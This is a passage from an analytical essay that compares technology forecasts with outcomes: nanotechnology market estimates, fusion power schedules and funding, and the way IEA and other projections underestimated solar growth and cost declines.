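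BCC Research, another market research firm, had been using a much narrower measure. Its report *Nanotechnology* (2010) put worldwide sales at $11.7 billion in 2009 and forecast just over $26 billion for 2015. A trillion dollars is 38 times that 2015 figure. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) divides the 2015 forecast into more than $19 billion of nanomaterials, $6.8 billion of tools for working at the nanoscale, and $234 million of nanodevices.

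That $26 billion was a forecast, but BCC later published estimates of actual sales. BCC Research's *Nanotechnology* (2014) put sales at $22.9 billion in 2013, when Lux counted more than $1 trillion. ACerS Bulletin's *Nanotechnology market expected to reach $90.5B by 2021* gave a figure of $34.3 billion for 2015. BCC Research (2017) described its 2015 numbers as data and its 2016 numbers as estimates. BCC's forecast was therefore too low, although the firm may have changed what it counted between editions.

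Nanodevices did much worse than the market as a whole. BCC Research had expected their sales to grow from $31 million in 2009 to $234 million in 2015, but its *Global Nanotechnology Market to Reach $64.2 Billion in 2019* (2015) put them at $39 million in 2013. Most of the market was particles and thin films, including films for catalytic converters in cars.

### How a $5 material becomes a $200 sale

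Some cordless drills have batteries with nanostructured electrodes. Suppose a chemical company sells $5 of nanomaterial to a battery maker, which sells the battery for $35 to a toolmaker, which sells the finished drill for $200. Counting only nanomaterials gives $5, while counting nano-enabled products gives $200, 40 times as much. Adding up the sales at every stage, as Battelle did for genomics, would give $240.

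If nanoscale parts make up a share *s* of a product's price, then

full price ÷ value of the nanoscale parts = 1 ÷ *s*

When *s* is 2.5 percent, the ratio is 40. In Cientifica's example, a $100 dose of a drug contains 10 cents of nanomaterial, so the ratio is 1,000. The calculation is only approximate for the whole market because BCC also counts microscopes and other tools that never become part of a product.

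Nanowerk used color pigments to illustrate this method. American companies sold $2 billion to $3 billion of pigments a year, a figure that excluded the price of the products painted or printed with them. If the same pigments were nanoparticles, analysts using the full-price method would report a market of many hundreds of billions of dollars.

Estimating what nanotechnology adds to the drill means comparing the drill with the product that people would otherwise have bought. If a similar drill with an ordinary battery sells for $180 and costs the same to make, the improvement is worth $20 to the seller, not $5 or $200, and perhaps more to a customer who would have paid extra. The OECD and National Nanotechnology Initiative's *International Symposium on Assessing the Economic Impact of Nanotechnology* (2012) reports that a British government department developed a method of this kind. But 12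 years after the trillion-dollar forecast, the symposium's organizers saw few generally accepted methods.

### Fixing the measure in advance

Lux's count is closer than BCC's to what Roco described, because the original estimate covered whole products. But the estimate was for products in which nanotechnology plays a key role, and a product can contain nanotechnology without meeting that condition. Nanowerk reported that Lux would include every Chevrolet Impala because one component contained nanoparticles. On the original wording, the realized-to-promised ratio probably lies between BCC's 0.03 and Lux's 1 or more, and narrowing that range requires deciding what "key role" means.

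The foundation could have avoided this problem by defining the measure before the due date. It needed to list the kinds of products that would count, choose between their full price and the value of their nanoscale parts, and publish a starting figure on the same basis. Naming an independent organization to do the counting would also have helped. The starting figure affects how ambitious the forecast was. Lux estimated 2004 sales at $13 billion for emerging nanotechnology alone and $158 billion with established nanotechnology included. Reaching $1 trillion by 2015 would have required growth of about 48 percent a year from the lower figure and 18 percent from the higher one.

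Comparing each firm's forecasts with its own later estimates comes closer to a fair test:

| Forecast | Later estimate | Estimate ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lux for 2010: about $1.5 trillion | Lux: $339 billion | 0.23 |
| Lux for 2014: $2.6 trillion | About $1.4 trillion, if growth of 37 percent continued after 2013 | 0.5 |
| BCC for 2015: $26 billion | BCC: $34.3 billion | 1.3 |

Lux's forecast for 2010 was too high by a factor of more than four, even though Nanowerk reported it in 2007, only three years ahead. Lux's estimates supported the claim that the foundation's forecast had come true early, but they also show that Lux's own forecasts were much too high. BCC's narrower forecast was too low. None of the later figures is an official statistic, and the firms disagreed even on narrow categories. Lux expected $3.6 billion of nanomaterial sales in 2010, while BCC had already counted $9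 billion in 2009.

BCC acknowledged, in a summary in PR Newswire's *The Maturing Nanotechnology Market*, that estimates differ partly because some analysts include decades-old materials, such as the carbon black in tires, and some count the full value of finished products. Buyers could learn this from the report, but people usually quoted the headline figure without this explanation.

### Public spending and what reviewers could trace to it

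Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for nanotechnology from 2001 through 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). The total since 2001 exceeds $45 billion, including the $2.2 billion President Biden requested for 2025, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden's 2025 Budget*.

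The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, review the initiative every few years. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) was an early attempt to find out what the money had achieved. Its committee could not verify the basis of Lux's estimates. Federal agencies kept records of inventions, patents and licenses but didn't link these to nanotechnology funding, so the committee couldn't connect the spending to results. It expected nanotechnology to affect many industries but saw no clear way to measure the economic effect. It also warned that turning a discovery into a product often takes 20 years or more.

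A later review, the National Academies' *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure*, compares about $40 billion of federal investment from 2002 to 2022 with nearly $1 trillion of revenue at private nanotechnology companies. Kiley's *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy* (2023) gives a similar revenue total, which comes from a study that the initiative commissioned from the Parnin Group, a consultancy. Kiley, a contractor at the initiative's coordination office, wrote that the numbers hint at a "tremendous multiplier effect."

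Dividing that revenue by the federal spending gives $25 per federal dollar. This ratio is not a return on the program, for much the same reasons that Battelle's 141 to 1 is not, although the Parnin Group added up company revenue instead of using input-output analysis. The trillion dollars in revenue is also a total for American companies over two decades, whereas the forecast was for a trillion dollars worldwide every year.

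The study estimated a U.S. impact of $67 billion to $83 billion for 2022. Adding microelectronics and semiconductors raised the range to $268 billion to $297 billion. Kiley correctly argued that every competitive chip now has nanoscale features, but chipmakers had been shrinking their circuits for decades before the initiative began.

*Impact of the NNI on the U.S. economy* (Kiley, 2022) gives Census Bureau figures for 2017, which don't depend on a consultant's choice of products. More than 3,700 companies described their main business as nanotechnology research and development, and together they had 171,000 employees and $42 billion of revenue. The count misses companies, such as chipmakers, that use nanotechnology but chose another category. However, the revenue figure can include payments for work that never leads to a product, and some of those payments may come from the government.

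### What venture investors earned

Venture capital firms put $632 million into American nanotechnology start-ups in 2007, more than four times the amount in the year before the initiative began. O'Neal reported nearly $1.3 billion more from January 2008 to July 2010. These figures count money invested, so they don't show the rate of return. Nordan counted only 14 nanotechnology start-ups that had gone public by 2008, while Lux had estimated that about 1,200 existed in 2004. Lux took its venture figures from its own report, "How Venture Capitalists Are Misplaying Nanotech."

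Nanotube producers showed early signs of overbuilding. The National Research Council cited an estimate that their factories were using no more than half their capacity, and concluded that returns on investment in them were probably very low or negative. Like fiber suppliers in the dot-com era, the producers had built more capacity than customers yet needed.

Nordan's main example of success was A123Systems, a Massachusetts company whose nanostructured electrodes went into DeWalt power tool batteries. It had grown from a few dozen employees to more than 1,000 in four years. A123 went public in 2009 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2012, and a Chinese auto parts maker bought most of the business. One bankruptcy is weak evidence about venture returns, which depend heavily on a few big winners. The returns on nanotechnology also depend, again, on how it is defined. The Parnin Group classed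 mRNA vaccines as nanotechnology because tiny fat particles carry the mRNA into cells. By that definition, the early backers of the vaccine maker Moderna, who made many times their money, were nanotechnology investors.

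## Fusion power

Fusion power would generate electricity from the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they join. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would master it within two decades. By late 2026 no fusion plant had sold any electricity, and only one machine had produced more fusion energy than it delivered to the fuel target. Many researchers blame governments for never funding faster schedules, and an American plan from 1976 partly supports them. But the governments behind ITER, the largest fusion experiment, kept paying while its estimated cost rose about fivefold, and they now expect it to start 18 years later than first planned.

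### Energy gain and net electricity

Most fusion reactor designs burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in useful numbers only at temperatures above 100 million degrees, where the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Magnetic machines hold a thin plasma with strong magnets, usually in a ring-shaped chamber called a tokamak. Laser machines crush a small pellet of fuel so fast that it burns before it can fly apart.

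Physicists measure progress mainly by scientific gain:

gain = fusion energy released ÷ energy delivered to the fuel

A gain of 1 is called breakeven. The Lawson criterion relates gain to the fuel's density, its temperature, and how long it keeps its heat. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) warn in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that meeting this criterion is only one of many equally important tests of whether a design could become a commercial plant. JET, a European tokamak in England, produced the best magnetic fusion result so far, 16 megawatts at a gain of 0.63 in 1997, according to Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026) in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*.

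A power plant needs far more than breakeven because it loses energy twice. It turns perhaps a third of its heat into electricity, and perhaps a third of the electricity it feeds to the heating equipment reaches the plasma. The gain it needs just to run its own heating is then

1 ÷ (⅓ × ⅓) = 9

ITER's designers are aiming for a gain of 10, with 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. ITER will not generate electricity, but *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* (2022) calculates how much a plant with those figures could sell. The plant would turn the 500 megawatts into about 170 megawatts of electricity and use about 150 of those to supply the heating. Magnets, pumps and cooling also need power. According to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline to be submitted in June*, ITER may need another 300 megawatts of electricity,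 so a power station with its performance would use more than it made.

A fusion plant would also have to make its own tritium, which has a half-life of 12 years and barely exists in nature. The usual plan is to surround the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons from the fusion reaction hit it. Rafelski and Steinmetz calculate that a large plant would burn about 160 kilograms of tritium a year, while licensed laboratories typically store 10 to 100 grams. They consider making enough tritium harder than reaching breakeven, though they are critics of ITER who favor other kinds of fusion.

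### Predictions since 1955

Bhabha forecast controlled fusion "within the next two decades" while presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy (quoted by Gateway House). Some scientists thought this highly optimistic, but Time reported that Bhabha considered it conservative. *Progress in Fusion*, an early bulletin from the International Atomic Energy Agency, already noted that the first enthusiasm had not taken enough account of the difficulties.

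In 1968 David Rose, a fusion researcher at MIT, expected full-scale development to begin within five years and fusion to reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that. Science News revisited the forecast in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*.

| Year | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha | Controlled fusion energy by 1975 | Missed |
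| 1968 | David Rose | Power on the grid between about 1993 and 2003 | Missed |
| 1976 | US government planners | Demonstration reactor between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget | Budgets not granted, no reactor |
| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration plant around 2000 | Missed |
| 2010 | Danny Hillis, inventor | Experiment with more energy out than in by the end of 2020 | December 2022, counting only laser energy |

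The table leaves out more cautious forecasts. In the early 1980s, for example, members of Congress also heard estimates that fusion power would take 40 to 50 years, which would mean between the early 2020s and the early 2030s.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 published statements from 1985 to 2022 about the wait for a first fusion plant. Their fitted curve gives an expected wait of 19.3 years in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. Adding each wait to its year gives expected dates of about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. If the forecasts had been accurate, the wait would have shrunk by ten years every decade, but it did so only between 2013 and 2023.

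That is somewhat encouraging, but the sample is weak. Several of the 45 entries repeat the joke that fusion is always 30 or 50 years away, and Takeda and his colleagues counted the joke's number as the writer's own estimate. A straight line fitted to the same data shows no statistically significant decline in the predicted wait.

### The American plan of 1976

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) is the best-known conditional forecast in fusion. It describes five levels of effort, from research at an arbitrary budget to a crash program, and estimates when each would produce a demonstration reactor, a working power station that companies could copy.

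| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No total | No average |
| Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.5 billion |

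The planners expected a slow program to cost slightly more in total than a faster one, because staff and running costs would continue for longer. Only the crash program would cost much more, because it would build more machines at once.

Later writers often give larger sums than the plan does. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021) puts the maximum effort at about $9 billion a year for 11 years, but the plan's own total averages $1.5 billion a year in 1978 dollars, or roughly $6 billion in 2021 dollars.

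Congress never paid for the faster programs. The Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress, listed the actual budgets with price indices in OTA's *Data for Figures*, which makes it possible to convert them to 1978 dollars:

| Fiscal year | Actual budget, millions of 1978 dollars | Planned for a reactor in 2005 | Planned for a reactor in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 332 | 303 | 410 |
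| 1982 | 297 | 403 | 755 |
| 1984 | 264 | 413 | 648 |
| 1986 | 181 | 506 | 794 |

At first, American spending was slightly above the level the planners wanted for a reactor in 2005. Over the whole period from 1978 to 1986, it was about 73 percent of that level and 45 percent of the level they wanted for a reactor in 1998. The gap then widened. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) describes a 40 percent cut for 1996, which left the program about as small as it had been in the early 1970s.

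Steven Cowley, a British fusion physicist, told the New Yorker that the United States had spent close to "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there" (quoted in a blog post, Steger 2021). The remark describes US spending in the later decades better than in the late 1970s.

### A promise that depended on money

Fusion researchers still use this history to defend their record. Columbia Engineering's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* argues that for much of the time governments funded the work at a "sub-critical level." The defense is logically sound, because a forecast of a reactor in 1998 on an aggressive budget fails only if Congress provides the budget and no reactor appears. Congress didn't provide it, so the forecast was never tested and has no realized-to-promised ratio.

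However, the planners assumed technical success as well as funding: physics and engineering had to go well enough at each step to justify the next. One early step, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, did get its money. The planners expected it to start in mid-1981 and to be the first tokamak to burn deuterium and tritium. It started in December 1982, did not use tritium in quantity until 1993, and reached a gain of only about 0.3. Tight budgets probably explain part of that delay, but JET, which European governments funded, didn't reach breakeven either. The planners estimated that the United States accounted for only about a third of the world's fusion effort.

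A conditional date is also of limited use to someone deciding whether to invest. If the date is realistic only with full funding, then

chance of success by the date = chance of full funding × chance of success with full funding

If a program has a 20 percent chance of full funding and a 50 percent chance of success once funded, the chance that it is fully funded and succeeds is 10 percent. The 1976 fusion planners openly stated that others would decide the funding. People who later quoted the planners' dates without the budgets were in effect assuming that full funding was certain.

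The defense doesn't apply to the goal that Congress set four years later. *Public Law 96-386* (1980) called for an engineering test device by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. Carter signed it and praised "highly encouraging" experiments in *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement* (1980). Physics Today reported that the Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious. The legislators who chose the date also controlled the funding, so their failure to provide it is part of the reason the promise failed.

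### ITER's changing schedule

ITER is a tokamak under construction in southern France. Physics World traces the idea to 1985, and according to a 1997 source, the machine was expected to be running by 2010. In 2006, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it.

| Official schedule | First operation | Deuterium-tritium fuel | Estimated construction cost |
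|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | Early 2020s | About €5 billion |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | About €15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | About €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | About €25 billion |

The totals are approximate and not adjusted for inflation. According to IFPiLM, a Polish plasma physics institute, the full cost is hard to estimate because members mostly contribute components instead of cash. Even so, a fivefold increase is far beyond the average overrun for any type of public works in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data. Construction was supposed to take ten years and will take about 28.

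The nine-year delay in first operation that ITER announced in 2024 makes the project's slip look worse than it was, because the old and new schedules define first operation differently. Under the 2016 schedule, engineers would have made a brief, low-energy plasma in 2025 and then resumed assembling the machine. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, called that test "really rather symbolic" in Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. ITER (2024) replaced it with 27 months of research on a more complete machine. Of the milestones that appear in both schedules, full magnetic energy slipped by three years and deuterium-tritium operation by four.

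A presentation by Becoulet gives ITER's reasons for the delay, which include late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, the pandemic, and "unrealistic plans," but not a lack of money. ITER is therefore evidence against underfunding as a general explanation, although a collaboration that divides its components among seven partners may be slower than a national program with the same budget.

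### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 lasers at a fuel capsule. The US government built it mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding them. Its scientists aimed for ignition by 2012. On December 5, 2022, they delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser energy to the target, and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of about 1.5. By April 2025 they had reached a gain of about 4.

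The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules of electricity for the 2022 shot, about 100 times the energy the fusion released. A plant that had equally inefficient lasers and turned a third of its heat into electricity would need a gain of about 440 just to power the lasers. Newer lasers waste much less energy, but a plant would also have to fire at least once a second. The facility fires about once a day.

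Danny Hillis predicted an experiment by the end of 2020 that produced "more harnessable energy than was used to ignite it." Long Now, the foundation that recorded the bet, calls the prediction two years premature. That is fair if the energy used means only the laser light, but the prediction still hasn't come true if it means the electricity used to power the laser.

### What private companies promised

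The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, counted nearly $10 billion of investment in fusion companies by mid-2025. Some of these companies had already missed their first deadlines. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (Manheimer, 2024) lists several of those deadlines.

| Company | Money raised | Dates promised | Position in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | $4 billion | Test machine in 2025, power on the grid by 2033 | No net fusion energy by August |
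| Helion | About $1.5 billion | Breakeven by 2017, net electricity as early as 2024, power for Microsoft in 2028 | No net electricity, full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
| TAE Technologies | About $1.3 billion by mid-2025 | Commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020 | No commercial reactor |
| Lockheed Martin | Internal funds | Prototype by 2019, commercial use by 2024 | No prototype power plant |

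Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced in July that it had raised another $1 billion. The round was the largest in fusion since the company raised $1.8 billion in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Fusion’s best-funded bet raised another $1bn*, links investors' interest to AI's demand for electricity.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building SPARC, a tokamak in Massachusetts whose superconducting magnets are much stronger than ITER's. A stronger field can hold a denser plasma, so the machine can be far smaller. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), the company argues that SPARC will be the second machine, after the National Ignition Facility, to release more energy than its fuel receives. In early 2026 it was aiming to switch SPARC on in 2027, two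 years later than it first planned. Its chief executive, Robert Mumgaard, told the Guardian in 2018 that fusion could be on the grid in 15 years, or by 2033 (quoted in Fabius Maximus, *The bright light of fusion might burn away climate doomsters’ fears*, 2018). The company plans to open a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s.

Helion, in Washington State, promised much more, agreeing in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) found that during 2026 the company removed from its website the prediction that its first plant, Orion, would produce electricity by 2028. Helion now promises "initial operations" in 2028 without defining them. A Helion executive told a conference that the plant would certainly not reach its full 50 megawatts that year.

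Helion has also changed the goal for Polaris, its current prototype, from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion." A machine that used 100 units of electricity and recovered one unit from fusion would meet the new goal but fall far short of the old one. The company said that people in the industry had not defined net electricity well. As with the nanotechnology market, defining a goal after forecasting it makes it easier to announce success.

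Two plasma physicists published criticisms of Helion's approach in 2026. Timothée Nicolas concluded that a machine like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner questioned whether the fuel's nuclei could stay much hotter than its electrons, as the design requires. Helion replied that it can recover electricity before the nuclei cool, and much more efficiently than older estimates assume. The company publishes little data, so outsiders can't yet settle the dispute.

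Construction has still moved forward. In June, state officials granted Orion licenses for radioactive materials and emissions (Łysoń, 2026, *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*). The same month, investors valued Helion at $15.5 billion, up from a little over $5 billion in early 2025 (Proctor, 2026, *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*). Helion added $35 million to its funding round in September, a week after Neuhauser's article (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

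### Counting an unfinished program

No fusion plant sells electricity yet, so fusion has not raised productivity by making power cheaper. Early investors in Helion have large gains on paper, and some could profit by selling to later investors, as early biotechnology investors did. The public has gained some science, better magnets and many trained physicists, but nobody has put a convincing value on them. A plant that opens in the 2040s would have to compete with solar power, whose cost has fallen steeply.

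In a base rate, each expired promise of fusion electricity counts as a miss, with a realized-to-promised ratio of 0. Promises for 2033 don't count yet. The expired promises are not independent cases, though, because the same unsolved problems caused most of them to fail.

It is too harsh to count fusion as a miss on the separate question of whether it will ever work. Statisticians call such a case censored, because they know only that the wait is longer than the time so far. Leaving out censored cases, as a sample of only completed railways or approved drugs does, makes the record look better than it is. Suppose five of ten programs delivered after ten years, and the other five have delivered nothing after 30. The average wait for the finished programs is ten years, but the average for all ten programs will be at least 20 years.

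A physicist with 60 years in the field wrote in Physics Today that, as a rough rule, the reactor was 10 years away when the research programs were 10 years old and 30 years away when they were 30. This pattern is consistent with a power law in which the chance of waiting longer than *t* years is proportional to 1 ÷ *t*. Under that law, a program that has already taken *t* years has an even chance of taking at least another *t*. American fusion research began in 1951, so in 2026 the rule gives an even chance of success by 2101. This estimate is a pure outside view, and it ignores the 2022 ignition result and the stronger magnets. An investor who thinks those advances justify a date in the 2030s is relying on the inside view, as Bhabha did in 1955.

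## Technologies whose forecasts were too low

In 2012 the International Energy Agency projected that the world would have just over 600 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2035. By the end of 2025 the world already had about 2,900. In the early 1980s, McKinsey reportedly told AT&T to expect about 900,000 American mobile phone subscribers in 2000, but there were 109 million that year. Anyone who studies only disappointing technologies will miss such cases and conclude that forecasts are nearly always too high.

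### What a list of disappointments leaves out

People still quote the fusion forecasts of the 1950s because they failed. Measuring how often forecasts of a given kind are wrong requires counting all of them, including the accurate ones that nobody had a reason to mention again. Suppose that out of 1,000 forecasts, 300 turn out far too high, 300 far too low and 400 about right. If writers later recall half of those that were far too high, a tenth of those that were far too low and none of the accurate ones, they will list 150 that were far too high and 30 that were far too low. Forecasts that were far too high will then make up 83 percent of the list, compared with 30 percent of all the forecasts made.

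Adding a few famous successes doesn't make the list representative, because people remember those for being spectacular. Solar power shows that forecasts can also be far too low, but not how often this happens. Measuring that requires starting from the forecasts instead of the outcomes. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland describe in pv magazine how they did this for one organization, checking every edition of the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. The report's projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate, but those for solar power were far too low.

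### Solar power and the IEA

The early projections appear in three pv magazine articles, *EuPD Research* (2011), *IEA renewables to rival coal by 2035* and *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). A fourth, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), gives the IEA's own count of actual additions and output, and Elshurafa's *Trends in global solar photovoltaic installation in 2025* gives total capacity. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

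| IEA projection | Projected | Result | Result ÷ projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011: solar electricity in 2035 | 740 TWh | About 2,800 TWh in 2025 | 3.8 |
| 2012: solar capacity in 2035 | Just over 600 GW | About 2,900 GW in 2025 | 4.8 |
| 2018: capacity added per year by 2035 | 90 GW | 605 GW in 2025 | 6.7 |
| Early 2024: capacity added in 2024 | About 393 GW | About 593 GW | 1.5 |

Only the last row compares a forecast with the result for the same year. It comes from Canary Media's *Chart*, which used a late-2024 estimate by the think tank Ember. If the other rows used the values projected for 2025, the ratios for 2011 and 2012 would be higher. The ratio for 2018 would be somewhat lower, because the agency expected yearly additions to decline gradually toward 90 GW.

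American government forecasters made a similar mistake. EIA's *International Energy Outlook 2016* (2016) projected that the United States would have a total of 32 GW of solar capacity by 2025. According to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026), the country added 43 GW in 2025 alone, a weak year for new installations.

The IEA underestimated solar growth for years. Figures from Greenpeace and EPIA, a European solar trade association, imply that solar capacity grew about 36 percent a year from 2000 to 2009, but the IEA's 2011 outlook projected that solar generation would grow 15 percent a year. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest installations, but kept projecting that installations would stay flat from there.

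The agency explained its doubts about faster growth in IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, written after the 2018 outlook. Yearly additions had grown 27 percent a year for five years, to 97 GW in 2017. At that pace they would exceed 2,100 GW in 2030, more than six times the capacity of all the power plants that the world built in 2015. Meeting the existing targets of the largest markets would take only about 70 GW a year. Solar power also loses value as it spreads, because the panels all produce at midday. These were sensible arguments from the details of the case, but extrapolating the trend gave a much better forecast:

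97 × 1.27⁸ ≈ 656 GW in 2025

The actual figure was 92 percent of that, but the extrapolation now seems to be failing. It implies about 830 GW for 2026, while the trade group SolarPower Europe expects 612 GW, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). That would be an 8 percent drop by the group's count and the first decline in more than 20 years, mostly because China changed its policies. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the IEA now expects 3.6 terawatts of new solar between 2026 and 2031. Over six years that is roughly the 2025 rate, so the agency is again forecasting flat annual additions, though this time it may be right.

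Defenders of the agency say that its long-range scenarios are not forecasts. The scenario behind the older numbers assumed that governments would carry out only the policies they had announced. That condition didn't hold, as with the American fusion plan of 1976, but this time governments did more than assumed. China's target for 2020 rose from 1.8 GW, set in 2008, to 105 GW by the end of 2016.

This defense is only partly convincing. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) notes that the IEA described its model as "designed to replicate how energy markets function." Projections that assumed stronger policies were also too low. In a 2022 scenario in which the world reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, solar additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040, barely above the 2025 rate. The early 2024 figure was also an ordinary forecast,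 for a year that had already begun.

Commercial forecasts were closer but also tended to be too low. pv magazine reports that the research firm BloombergNEF's first-quarter forecasts have averaged about 10 percent below actual solar installations since 2011. In 2019 BloombergNEF expected 124 to 157 GW of installations for 2021, and later raised that to 160 to 209 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

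### Wright's law and the cost of solar power

Forecasters underestimated the fall in solar costs by at least as much. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of solar system costs for 2010 to 2020 from nine teams whose models inform climate policy. The average projected decline was 2.6 percent a year, and no projection reached 6 percent. Actual costs fell 15 percent a year. A system that cost $1,000 in 2010 would have cost about $770 in 2020 under the average projection and at least $540 under the most optimistic one. At the actual rate, it cost about $200.

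Way and his colleagues prefer a much simpler method known as Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative output ÷ starting cumulative output)^(−b)

Unit cost falls by 1 − 2^(−b) with each doubling, so b = 0.32 means a 20 percent decline. If the 1,000th unit costs $100, the 2,000th costs $80, the 4,000th $64 and the 8,000th about $51. Each doubling lowers unit cost by the same percentage but requires twice as many new units as the one before.

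For solar power, the decline in cost per doubling of output can be estimated from how fast output grew and how fast costs fell. Way and colleagues report that output grew 44 percent a year for 30 years, or doubled about every 1.9 years. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) finds that panel and installation costs each fell about 12 percent a year. Each doubling therefore left costs at about 78 percent of their previous level (0.88^1.9), a decline of about 22 percent.

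Because costs fall at that rate with each doubling of capacity, forecasts that underestimate growth also overestimate cost. The IEA's 2012 outlook projected that solar capacity would rise from 67 GW to 600 GW by 2035, which is 3.2 doublings and would cut costs to 46 percent of their starting level. By 2025 capacity had doubled 5.4 times, enough to cut costs to 26 percent of that level. Overestimated costs then make slow growth look reasonable. Modelers strengthened this effect by limiting how fast solar could spread and by setting minimum costs, which real costs repeatedly fell below.

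Way and his colleagues used a version of Wright's law that also estimates its own margin of error. It builds on *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017). In tests on 50 technologies, researchers made about 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only the cost data available at a past date. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. But when Way and his colleagues tested it on solar, wind and batteries, they supplied the actual later output, which an investor at the time would have had to guess. A Wright's law forecast published in 2010 is more impressive. It came far closer to the solar costs of 2020 than any of the models did.

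Wright's law also doesn't guarantee that a new technology will get cheaper. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Forecasters can identify improving technologies from decades of data, which the backer of a new technology usually doesn't have.

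The law also does not prove that building more panels makes them cheaper. Costs might instead fall with time, regardless of how much is built, as in the generalized form of Moore's law. When output grows exponentially, the two laws give nearly the same forecasts, so past data can hardly separate them. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of American production in the Second World War that found evidence that demand lowers costs, but a simple time trend predicted costs about as well.

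Newer projections are better. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared about 570 scenarios with their own forecasts and found that 85 percent of the scenarios' solar costs were above the median of those forecasts. But most of the gap disappeared once they corrected the scenarios' outdated starting costs.

### Who profited from solar power

Selling more panels doesn't guarantee more revenue. If installations grow 27 percent a year while prices fall 15 percent, revenue grows only about 8 percent a year, because 1.27 × 0.85 ≈ 1.08. After eight years, the industry sells nearly seven times as many panels for 1.8 times the revenue.

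Manufacturers often failed to earn a profit on that money. PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity* reports that a price war helped drive record installations but made production unprofitable for many leading Chinese manufacturers. Saur Energy's *Global solar additions set for first decline in 2026* quotes S&P Global on "ultra-thin margins across the supply chain." Earlier, Germany's Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012, and the main subsidiary of China's Suntech, once the largest panel maker, followed in 2013.

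These failures show that a manufacturer could have forecast demand correctly in 2010 and still gone bankrupt. Its competitors' costs were falling too, and buyers could easily switch to a cheaper panel, so much of the gain went to customers. The failures alone don't give an average return on solar investment, which would have to include survivors such as First Solar, as well as solar farm owners, who buy panels instead of making them.

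### The mobile phone forecast

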